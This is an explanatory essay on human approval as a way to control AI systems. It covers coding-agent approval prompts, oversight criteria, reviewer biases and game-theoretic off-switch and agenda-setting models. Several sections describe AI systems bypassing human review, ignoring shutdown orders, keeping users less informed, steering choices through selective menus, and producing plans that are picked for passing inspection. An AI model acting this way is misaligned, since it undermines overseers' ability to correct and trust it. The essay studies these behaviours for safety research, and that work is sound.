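# Limits of human approval and choice as a way of controlling AI systems

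## What a human decision point is and what it is meant to do

Many plans for keeping AI under human control depend on a person's approval. A system prepares an action or a judgement, and a person decides whether it goes ahead. This arrangement is usually called a "human in the loop", a phrase that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces to three fields. In aviation, the human's role was to prevent harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it was to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning, it was to provide feedback for further training. Someone who uses an AI agent (a program that works through many steps towards a goal with little direction) now has all three roles at once, usually while trying to do their own work.

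Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is one example. In Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. When it is about to run a project's tests, for instance, the screen shows a short description, the command (`npm test`) and a question asking whether to proceed. Anthropic's documentation lists four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands like this one; yes, and switch to auto mode, where a second AI model reviews actions in the developer's place; and no.

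A decision point is a moment like this, when an AI-driven process waits for a person to approve, reject or choose. The person who decides is the reviewer, whatever their job title, and the command they are reviewing is the proposal. The default outcome is what happens if they refuse or do nothing. Here it is safe because the command does not run.

Two of the four answers also remove later decision points. A "don't ask again" rule for a command normally applies to every future session in the same code repository, so one keystroke can approve hundreds of later uses. Claude Code also has a built-in list of read-only commands that run without a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the standard preset for its rival agent, Codex, lets the agent edit files and run commands freely inside the working directory, but the agent must request approval to edit files outside that directory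 or use the network. Those requests go to the user by default, though a setting can send eligible ones to a reviewing AI agent. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start in auto mode by default, so the prompt for `npm test` now appears mainly to developers who have chosen to see it.

### Four forms of decision point

At the `npm test` prompt, the user approves or rejects a single proposal. A radiologist who confirms or overrules an AI finding on one scan makes the same kind of decision.

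Choosing from a menu is a different task, because the reviewer picks among options that somebody else wrote. When Claude Code needs direction, it can ask the user up to four questions, each with two to four options, and work pauses until the user answers. The model writes both the questions and the options, according to Anthropic's developer guide. An application built on the agent can add an "Other" field for free text. Without that field, the user cannot choose a course of action that the model left out.

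Approval can also cover a whole plan or batch of actions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the files and writes a plan of the changes it would make, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user accepts the plan. The user has three basic options: accept and let auto mode take over, accept but review each edit, or keep planning. A user who chooses auto mode gives one approval in place of what might have been dozens. They see the purpose of the work, which a single command rarely reveals, but they no longer review each step.

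A standing power to stop the system reverses the default, so the agent carries on unless somebody interrupts it, and silence counts as consent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person with this power as "on the loop", watching and stepping in on exceptions, whereas a person "in the loop" approves each decision and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A stop button becomes a decision point only once someone has noticed a reason to press it, which requires a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one.

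### What the person is there for

The most familiar purpose of a human decision point is to catch errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective only where human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, rather than being a symbolic gesture.

A reviewer may also supply values the system lacks. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that people will bring ethical considerations and social norms into a decision and judge unusual cases better than a machine would. Often there is no error to correct. If a user has to choose between a database their team knows and a faster one it would have to learn, the right answer depends on what the user cares about.

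A human decision point is also meant to make someone responsible for what the system does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets two conditions for attributing responsibility to a person. The system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. A signature at the end of a process does not meet either condition by itself. The people who sign seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about a drone crash, overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

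Finally, a human reviewer gives people affected by a decision someone to appeal to, and European data protection law includes a right to human intervention in some automated decisions for this reason. This benefits the rejected applicant or the patient, who may never have used the system.

A design can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. If one official at a benefits office confirms several hundred AI-prepared refusals a day, every letter has a name on it, but the official catches almost no mistakes. If the office moves that official to a complaints desk, claimants have someone who will listen, but wrongful refusals that nobody contests still stand. Similarly, when a software user chooses among three designs with the same security flaw, the choice reflects the user's taste but leaves the flaw in place. People therefore learn little from a claim that a system "has human oversight"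 unless they know which job the human is supposed to do.

### When oversight counts as effective

At a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, specialists from computing, psychology, philosophy and law discussed what effective oversight is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the seminar's working definition of human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe.

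The definition allows for three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, and so must know what is happening at that moment. The next is error detection, in which the person must recognise inadequate behaviour while the system appears to be working and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person must intervene on wrong outputs and leave good ones alone, so that human and machine together do better than either would alone. A reviewer who rejected every output would stop every error but would not achieve synergy, because the good outputs would be rejected too.

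This definition makes risk reduction the goal, so an arrangement could meet it even if the people affected had nobody to appeal to. It also covers much more than the single decision point. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, such as a developer watching for declining accuracy over many cases, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. When the reviewer at the decision point is weak, these other kinds of oversight may provide a stronger safeguard.

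The Dagstuhl definition is about results, whereas Sterz and colleagues derive four conditions from the reviewer's situation. First, the reviewer needs causal power, meaning that their action can make a relevant difference. They lack it if the stop button is broken or if their workplace ignores their objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". Second, the reviewer needs sufficient knowledge of the risk and of what would avert it. Third, they need self-control, the ability to decide on a course and follow it through. A person may lack this if they are sleep-deprived, or if they are alert but their job is so dull that their attention drifts. Fourth, they need fitting intentions, because a racist in charge of an admissions system could have causal power, knowledge and self-control and use them to do damage.

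Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. Moral responsibility, in their account, requires causal power, knowledge and self-control. A reviewer who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent a harm is therefore not morally responsible for it, whatever their employer wrote in the job description. Whether an overseer meets the conditions depends heavily on what counts as "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave vague because contexts differ. In practice, the four conditions are more useful for identifying inadequate oversight than for confirming that oversight is adequate.

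The `npm test` prompt shows that a person can meet some of these conditions without fully meeting the others. The developer has causal power, because "no" blocks the command. They know less than the screen suggests, because `npm test` runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and the prompt shows only the name. Their self-control may be good at first but poor by the sixtieth prompt. Their intentions conflict, because they want safe code but also want to finish. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a personnel manager who must guard against unfair selection and also invite only the strongest candidates.

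Three issues run through all the evidence on human decision points. The first is scale, or whether a person can still exercise knowledge and self-control when proposals arrive faster than anyone can study them. The second is pre-selection, which is any earlier step by the system that settles which cases, facts or options reach the reviewer. The third is how reliable the reviewer's judgement is once a case arrives. Addressing one issue can make another worse. Sterz and colleagues count pre-selection as a help, and give the example of a hiring tool that sets aside obviously fair evaluations so that the human has fewer to review. This eases the problem of scale but makes the human's control depend on the tool correctly identifying which evaluations are obviously fair.

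### Biases, and how to measure a reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or miss problems it doesn't flag, because one relies on the machine instead of checking for oneself. The tendency grows as the machine gets better. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to pay attention to other things when a system performs reliably, and that a long run without bad consequences can turn this into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Approval fatigue is a related problem in which reviewers scrutinize requests less as the requests pile up, whether or not they think highly of the system.

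Anchoring is the influence of a number or answer seen first on a later judgement. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more alert to facts that fit the score. The judge may read the whole file carefully and still be swayed, so telling people to check more thoroughly is a poor remedy. Letting them form a view before they see the score is more promising.

Researchers assess reviewers using signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs. Each decision on a proposal has one of four results. The table gives invented but consistent figures for two reviewers who each see 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are bad.

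| Result | What happened | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Bad proposal rejected | 84 | 10 |
| Miss | Bad proposal approved | 16 | 90 |
| False alarm | Good proposal rejected | 1,571 | 5 |
| Correct approval | Good proposal approved | 8,329 | 9,895 |

Let H be the share of bad proposals that a reviewer rejects and F the share of good ones they reject, and let z convert a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Two quantities then describe the reviewer:

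$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The first, d′, is sensitivity, which measures how well the reviewer tells bad proposals from good ones. At zero, the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The second, c, is the criterion, which is how much evidence the reviewer wants before rejecting a proposal. Both reviewers in the table have a sensitivity of 2 and differ only in criterion, which is 0 for the strict one and about 2.3 for the lenient one.

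It is tempting to call the lenient reviewer negligent, but the theory does not support that without more information. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for the best threshold. In the terms used here, a reviewer should reject when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a bad proposal as from a good one, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{\text{value of a correct approval} + \text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{value of a hit} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

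With one bad proposal in a hundred and equal stakes on both sides, β* is 99, and the lenient reviewer is behaving optimally even though nine in ten bad proposals get through. If the stakes in the lower line are 99 times those in the upper, β* falls to 1 and the strict reviewer is right, despite raising about nineteen false alarms for every hit. For the same reason, a high approval rate cannot by itself distinguish careless reviewers from sensible ones who see mostly harmless commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), for example, reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts, which could reflect either kind of reviewer.

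An interface can change people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before saying yes, and a check on accuracy alone can miss the change. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of sixteen words. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence with no recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in sensitivity, the ability to tell when the theme was present and when it was not. But people who saw a recommendation, with or without extra explanation, needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, while those who only explored the evidence had roughly the same criterion as people working alone. Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their criterion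 was no steadier. These were lay people solving word puzzles, so the size of the shift may not carry over to a hospital or a court.

These calculations require knowing which proposals were bad. A wrong diagnosis may become clear in time, but an unfair decision may never do so. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a hypothetical hiring system whose provider has set its own minimum selection rates for minority groups, and raises the question of whether the employer's overseer is bound by them. Whether the overseer's rejection of a proposal is a hit or a false alarm then depends on whose standard applies. Hits and misses have no meaning when the reviewer's role is to express a preference.

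The kinds of evidence differ mostly in how they deal with this difficulty. Researchers who build formal models assume the right answer, so they can prove what follows from their assumptions but not how often those assumptions hold. Experimenters know the right answer because they prepared the cases, sometimes by planting an error among real cases. They can isolate causes, but their participants rarely face the stakes of the real job. Records from deployed systems show real workloads and habits but seldom show which approvals were mistakes. Investigations and court rulings can establish in detail what a reviewer saw and was able to do, but they mostly cover cases that went badly, so they are a poor guide to how often problems occur. Trials of new designs can show that a change helped the people who tried it, on the tasks they were given.

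## Formal models of who should decide when the human and the AI know different things

An approval prompt gives the final say to a person who may know less about the proposal than the system that made it. Theorists have tried to work out when this is the right arrangement, using simple games that specify what each side knows and what each outcome is worth. Most of this work builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines when a machine has reason to leave its own off switch working. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game models any situation in which a system can hand a decision to a human, so it also describes a coding agent waiting for approval.

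### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and one possible action. The action has a value U to the human, positive if it would help and negative if it would do harm. The human knows U but cannot simply write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, for a payoff of U, switch itself off, for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0. Both players receive the same payoff, so the robot gains nothing from staying on for its own sake.

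A rational human approves when U is at least zero and refuses otherwise. Waiting therefore yields U whenever the action is good and 0 whenever it is bad, and the robot cannot do better than that by deciding alone:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the expected value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. Waiting is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would turn out to be good or bad.

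In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice says yes 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

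This advantage exists because Alice's answer carries information. If she refused at random, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. The advantage also shrinks as the robot learns what she wants and becomes less uncertain. If the assistant's range of possible values runs from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, studied a robot that learns a cook's taste in risotto from comparisons between recipes. They also found that the robot leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

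Designers cannot fix this by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

### What a fallible reviewer is worth

The case for an AI deferring to a human is weaker when the human can be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

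A numerical example shows how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, and the reviewer gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Acting at once yields 9 − 1 = 8. Wängberg and colleagues derived the value of deferring for any belief and any error rate, and here it comes to

$$0.9\,(1-e)\,(10) + 0.1\,e\,(-10) = 9 - 10e$$

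Review therefore helps only if the reviewer's error rate e is below 10%. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time makes outcomes worse, because most of their mistakes block good actions.

If the bad outcome is a loss of 100, acting at once yields −1, so without a reviewer the best choice is to switch off, which yields 0. Deferring to the reviewer yields 9 − 19e, which is better than switching off as long as the error rate e is below about 47%. The table extends the example to other losses.

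| Value of the bad outcome | Act at once | Switch off | Defer | Review helps if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 8 | 0 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| −90 | 0 | 0 | 9 − 18e | 50% |
| −100 | −1 | 0 | 9 − 19e | about 47% |
| −1,000 | −91 | 0 | 9 − 109e | about 8% |

As the possible loss grows, a poor reviewer at first becomes more useful. When the loss is 90, acting and switching off are equally good, so any reviewer more accurate than a coin toss helps. Above 90, a reviewer must be increasingly accurate to be useful, because without review the better choice is now not to act. When the loss is 1,000, a reviewer who errs a tenth of the time is worse than a ban. An organisation that adds a reviewer because the stakes are high should therefore also consider whether the system should be able to propose the action at all.

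The kind of error matters as much as the rate. The strict and lenient reviewers described earlier had the same sensitivity, but the strict one rejected 84% of bad proposals and 16% of good ones, while the lenient one rejected 10% of bad proposals and almost no good ones. If carrying out a bad proposal loses 10, acting at once yields 8, deferring to the lenient reviewer yields about 8.1, and deferring to the strict one yields about 7.4. If the loss is 100, deferring to the strict reviewer yields about 6 and deferring to the lenient one about 0, no better than switching off.

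Theorists often assume a more forgiving pattern of error. The human in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model makes most of their mistakes when U is close to zero, where mistakes cost little. Let β measure how erratic this human is, and let the robot's belief about U be a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that the robot does at least as well by waiting exactly when

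$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

A robot that strongly expects an action to help or to harm should decide alone, while one that is unsure should ask the human. If the human chooses erratically, asking is worthwhile over a narrower range of expectations.

Real reviewers may make mistakes in high-stakes cases as well as trivial ones. After reviewing hundreds of files in a day, an official may approve a disastrous proposal as readily as a harmless one. The theorist also chooses the error rate in these games, and it does not rise with the number of requests or change with the wording of a proposal. The formulas give the accuracy a reviewer needs, but only experiments can establish whether people reach it.

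The required accuracy can be very high. In the hotel example with the range from −10 to 90, Neth calculates that it is better to book without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2%. At 2%, the assistant would gain nothing by hearing Alice's answer first, because it would book the hotel whatever she said. Consulting a human therefore doesn't guarantee that the human has any control over the decision.

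That may be reasonable if the assistant's beliefs about Alice are sound. But the game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. Neth objects that once humans can err, safety depends on the robot's starting beliefs about those preferences, which are presumably just as hard to get right. Neth also questions whether real systems would reason as the game requires. A system that gives extra weight to worst cases, for example, may rationally avoid information that could mislead it.

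### When each side knows something the other does not

The human in the original game knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption while keeping the human perfectly rational and the payoff shared. In their File Deletion Game, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

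| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so they refuse and get 0. A user on version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5, which averages 2, so they approve. Since each version is equally likely, the policy yields 1 on average.

Under the best joint policy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code yields +3 or −1, an average of 1. When the code is modern, a user on version 1.0 refuses and a user on version 2.0 approves, for an average of 2.5. The policy averages 7/4 overall. It bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, and in a quarter of cases it runs code that a fully informed user would have refused.

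Part of the problem is that the prompt gives the user so little information. If the assistant could say which kind of code it had, the user would approve the two matching combinations and refuse the others. That would yield 2, with the user making every decision. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the system can communicate everything it has observed, at least one optimal policy has it always defer. The `npm test` prompt provides much less information, since it shows a script's name but not its contents. Partial improvements in communication can even reduce deference. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which allowing the system one more possible message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

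They also proved that if the system's observations are redundant, meaning that they add nothing about the state of the world to what the human has observed, there is an optimal policy in which the system always defers to the human. If the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy in which the system never defers. Both results hold even if neither player knows everything. A reviewer who sees only the system's own summary of a case, and brings no knowledge or preferences of their own, therefore has nothing to add as long as the system shares the human's goals and reasons well.

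One might expect a better-informed human to have more say, but that is not always so. In a variant of the game, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is to ask every time, which yields 1. If the user can see the whole number, the best policy is to run code A without asking and ask about code B, which yields 4/3.

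This happens because a user who sees only the "1" refuses everything on versions 1.0 and 1.1, so running code A without asking would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1. A user who sees the whole number approves on version 1.1, accepting the risk of −2 for the chance of +3. Running code A without asking this user therefore loses nothing extra on version 1.1, and it gains 1 on version 1.0, where the user would have refused for fear of the −5.

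The effect also appears when the user ignores what the assistant's request reveals. Giving such a user better information can lower the shared payoff, so a system that maximises the payoff could have an incentive to keep the user less informed. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### More rounds, costly answers and several systems

These games usually last one round, and asking the human is free. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, relaxed the assumptions one at a time. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns the human's goals by interacting with them. A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.)

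In one repeated game, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad action, and the human orders it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action was bad, but it has 99 rounds left, so it maximises its payoff by disobeying the order and asking about the other action. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves the problem. The human can then reject a proposal without ending the game, and the robot no longer has a reason to ignore a shutdown order.

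The assumption that the human is rational is also less plausible when decisions are repeated, because people find long plans harder to evaluate than single actions. The robot could ask about small steps instead, but the number of requests then grows with the length of the task. When each request takes the reviewer some effort, the best policy is usually to skip some of them. Freedman and Gleave doubt that anyone would want a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug.

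They also partly defend the approach. The disobedient robots in their examples mostly pause or ask about something else, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal the human just rejected. This suggests that control may "fail gracefully", at least while the robot shares the human's goals.

Another multi-step model, *The Oversight Game* (2025), has the system choose between acting and asking at each step, while the human chooses between trusting and overseeing. The human cannot override an action the system takes without asking, so human review depends on the system choosing to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) keeps this rule in a setting where both sides have private information, and applies separate penalties for asking and for overseeing.

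Several AI systems together may not defer to a human even if each would defer on its own. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign, under one marketing manager who sometimes makes mistakes. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget. If the other campaign is cancelled, each agent prefers asking the manager (0.49) to launching without asking (0.48). But when both campaigns could run, the only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch without asking. An agent that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The problem would disappear if the combined value of the two campaigns were the sum of their separate values.

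### Keeping the right to refuse

All these results assume that the system is pursuing the human's payoff. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens if a programming error makes this assumption false. The system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows how the gamble would turn out and advises the system. There is a 10% chance that the system's reward function contains a sign error, which turns the loss of 50 into a gain of 54.

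A faulty system always gambles, whatever the human advises. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. No game can yield more than 2, so the average is negative no matter what the human does. Adding an off switch does not help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the faulty version calculates an expected gain from continuing. But if the designers hard-wire obedience, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system gambles anyway. The working version then yields 1 and the faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9.

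The main reason to keep a human's right to refuse, even where a model shows that it lowers the expected payoff, is that the assistant may have a faulty goal. In the File Deletion Game, always asking yields 0.75 less per task than the best joint policy. Suppose that a faulty assistant would produce a payoff of −50 if it could bypass the user, and 0 if it had to ask, because the user would stop it. Always asking is then the better policy if the chance of a faulty goal exceeds about 1.5%. Garber and colleagues give a related reason for caution that applies even when the assistant has no fault. The payoff in a model may leave out some of what the human cares about, so the policy that maximises it may not be the one the human would want.

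The human's right to refuse has to keep working when the system has the fault it guards against. Carey shows that the losses return if the system can bypass the point where the human can stop it. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down also fails, because a working system would then shut down too and provide no benefit. Carey favours a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system and that the system has no incentive to disable.

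*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes building the priority into the system's objectives. Four of the five separate objectives, including deference to the human and keeping the off switch accessible, take strict priority over the fifth, the reward for completing the task. A system built this way would defer even when it calculated that acting alone would do more good.

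Neither approach makes the reviewer better at recognising a bad proposal. In the File Deletion example, always asking is worthwhile only because the example assumes the user will stop a faulty assistant. If the user approved the damaging action half the time, the chance of a fault would have to be about twice as high, roughly 3%, before always asking became worthwhile.

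## Formal models of choice from options the system has selected

A reviewer who recognises every bad proposal can still get a poor result if the system decides which proposals to make. Political scientists studied this problem in committees and referendums long before AI agents existed, and their basic model needs few changes to apply here.

### The power to write the proposal

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) considered a public body, such as a school board, that puts a budget to the voters and wants it to be as large as possible. They call this body the agenda setter. The voters can only accept or reject the budget. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed in law.

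The same reasoning applies to a single reviewer. Suppose an AI system proposes what percentage of a firm's customer emails it should answer by itself. The reviewer's ideal is 50, the system's ideal is 90, and the default if the reviewer refuses is 20. Each side prefers results closer to its own ideal. The reviewer accepts anything from 20 to 80, because nothing in that range is further from 50 than the default. The system therefore proposes 80. The reviewer approves without any error or pressure, and ends up 30 points from their ideal, as they would have if they had refused.

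If the reviewer's ideal is v, the default d lies below it and the system's ideal s lies above it, the result is

$$x = \min(s,\; 2v - d)$$

| Default outcome | Reviewer accepts | System proposes | Distance of result from reviewer's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 | 5 |
| 50 | only 50 | nothing | 0 |

A bad default gives the system more power, because the reviewer has more to lose by refusing. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that offers to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, however, the best size of the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a budget that they would all like to cut.

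When Congress was considering a bill to review federal programmes from a base of zero every five years, Romer and Rosenthal warned that an agency could use the threat of a zero budget to win more money if having no budget would be disastrous. A guaranteed moderate budget might control spending better.

The safe default at a coding agent's prompt, which is to do nothing if the developer refuses, has a similar weakness. A developer with a deadline may find that outcome so bad that they approve changes they dislike. They would be in a stronger position if the agent made a small, agreed repair whenever they refused a large rewrite.

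A right to amend also restores control, because the reviewer can change 80 to 50. The free-text "Other" field in some agents' menus offers this right in principle, but the reviewer has to know that 50 is possible and be able to describe it. Competition between systems can help a reviewer who can't do this. A rival system with an ideal of 10 could answer the proposal of 80 with 25, which is closer to what the reviewer wants, and the two systems would have to keep moving towards 50 to win approval.

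Sometimes the system does best by proposing nothing. If the default is 70, any change the reviewer would accept moves the outcome further from the system's preferred 90, so the system makes no proposal. A right to amend is then useless, and the reviewer needs the power to raise the question themselves.

In *The Setter Model*, a later review of this work, Rosenthal (1990) acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. One of its strongest assumptions is that the setter knows the voters' preferences. In the email example, the system has to know that the reviewer will accept 80 and refuse 81.

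### When the system has to guess

A system that doesn't know what the reviewer will accept may have to offer more choice. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, studied a proposer who has this uncertainty and can offer a menu. Suppose the system in the email example thinks there is a 60% chance that the reviewer's ideal is 30 and a 40% chance that it is 50. A reviewer with an ideal of 30 would refuse 80, so proposing 80 gives an average result of 44. A menu of 40 and 60 gives an average of 48, because the reviewer takes 40 if their ideal is 30 and 60 if it is 50 (assuming they settle ties in the system's favour). A reviewer with an ideal of 50 now gets a result 10 away from it instead of 30 away.

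Kartik and colleagues prove that the proposer sometimes does best to offer every option between the default and its own ideal, and the other side then often gets exactly what it wants. This is true if, within that range, options further from the default are less likely to be the other side's ideal. If they are more likely to be, and the proposer cares only about the average result, it offers only its own ideal. The proposer therefore gives the other side less choice when it expects them to agree with it.

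In this model, the reviewer is protected because the system doesn't know their preferences. An assistant with a record of thousands of a user's past decisions can estimate that user's preferences more accurately, and can go back to proposing 80.

An assistant can also steer a user's choice by asking questions, without showing all the options. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models a user who wants one of several items, such as restaurants, but does not know what each is worth to them. The assistant has a different goal, which could be advertising revenue or a public aim such as exposing people to balanced sources. Each question divides the items into groups. The user picks the group with the highest average value to them, and the questions continue until one item is left.

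An assistant can hide the best option by grouping it with poor ones. For example, if four restaurants are worth 6, 2, 3 and 9 to the user and the assistant earns most from the first, it can ask, "Would you like this one, or something else?" The other three average about 4.7, so the user takes the restaurant worth 6 and never learns about the one worth 9.

However, the assistant can't steer the user to the restaurants worth 2 or 3. The user always picks the group with the highest average, so the average value of the remaining items never falls. The final item is therefore worth at least the average of the whole set, which here is 5. This guarantee protects the user little when most items are worthless. If one of ten items is worth 9, another is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, the assistant can steer the user to the item worth 1.

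Not knowing the user's tastes limits the assistant further. Suppose four items are worth 0, 3, 0 and 9 to the user, and the assistant earns most from the first and least from the last. If it recommends the second item first, the user takes it, because the other three also average 3 and the model settles ties in the assistant's favour. If it starts with the first item, the user refuses. The user then compares the second item with the remaining two, which average 4.5, refuses it as well, and ends up with the last. No fixed order avoids this kind of failure for every possible user. Banchio and colleagues prove that the assistant's best response is to randomise its recommendations. With n items, this guarantees it at least 1/(n − 1) of what it would earn if it knew the user's values, or one ninth with ten items. That is a worst-case guarantee, and an assistant that knew something about the user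 would usually do better.

In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares a fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, and argues that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile. This fragility is useful to users whose interests differ from the platform's. A rule requiring assistants to follow a fixed, published order would make their steering less reliable, but it would also hamper well-meant guidance.

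The user's alternatives matter here as much as the default does in the setter model. If a user has no alternative to the assistant and knows nothing about hidden items, the assistant does best by showing only the item it profits from most. If the user may leave for an alternative whose value the assistant doesn't know, the assistant does best by giving every item some chance of appearing. The model doesn't let users ask for a complete list or look up a single restaurant, as real users can. Experiments with AI-prepared menus are a better guide than the model to how people respond.

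### Options selected for passing inspection

The people in these models judge correctly whatever the system shows them. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong (2014) considers what happens when they can be wrong. He imagines a malicious, superintelligent AI whose makers have confined it so well that it can only design possible future worlds and present them for inspection. The AI can't lie about its designs, and any world that people approve comes about exactly as designed. It can choose only which worlds to present, but Armstrong argues that this is enough to cause a disaster.

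The inspectors have a limited set of tests, and a world is far more complicated than any test of it. The AI can look for a world that passes every test and put the suffering where the tests won't detect it. Armstrong calls the result a siren world.

The argument also holds without the malicious AI. If siren worlds are possible, they are among the candidates, so a neutral program that selects whichever candidate best passes inspection may select one. Even if the selected world conceals nothing terrible, it is likely to be what Armstrong calls a marketing world, in which everything serves to impress the inspector. Extra checks do not solve the problem, because the search then favours worlds that pass those checks as well.

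In the comments, Armstrong connects the argument to a more familiar case where an AI simulates the consequences of its choice and people glance at the result before approving it. A coding agent that submits a plan for approval is a milder example. If its developers trained it on people's approval, the training was in effect already a search for plans that people approve.

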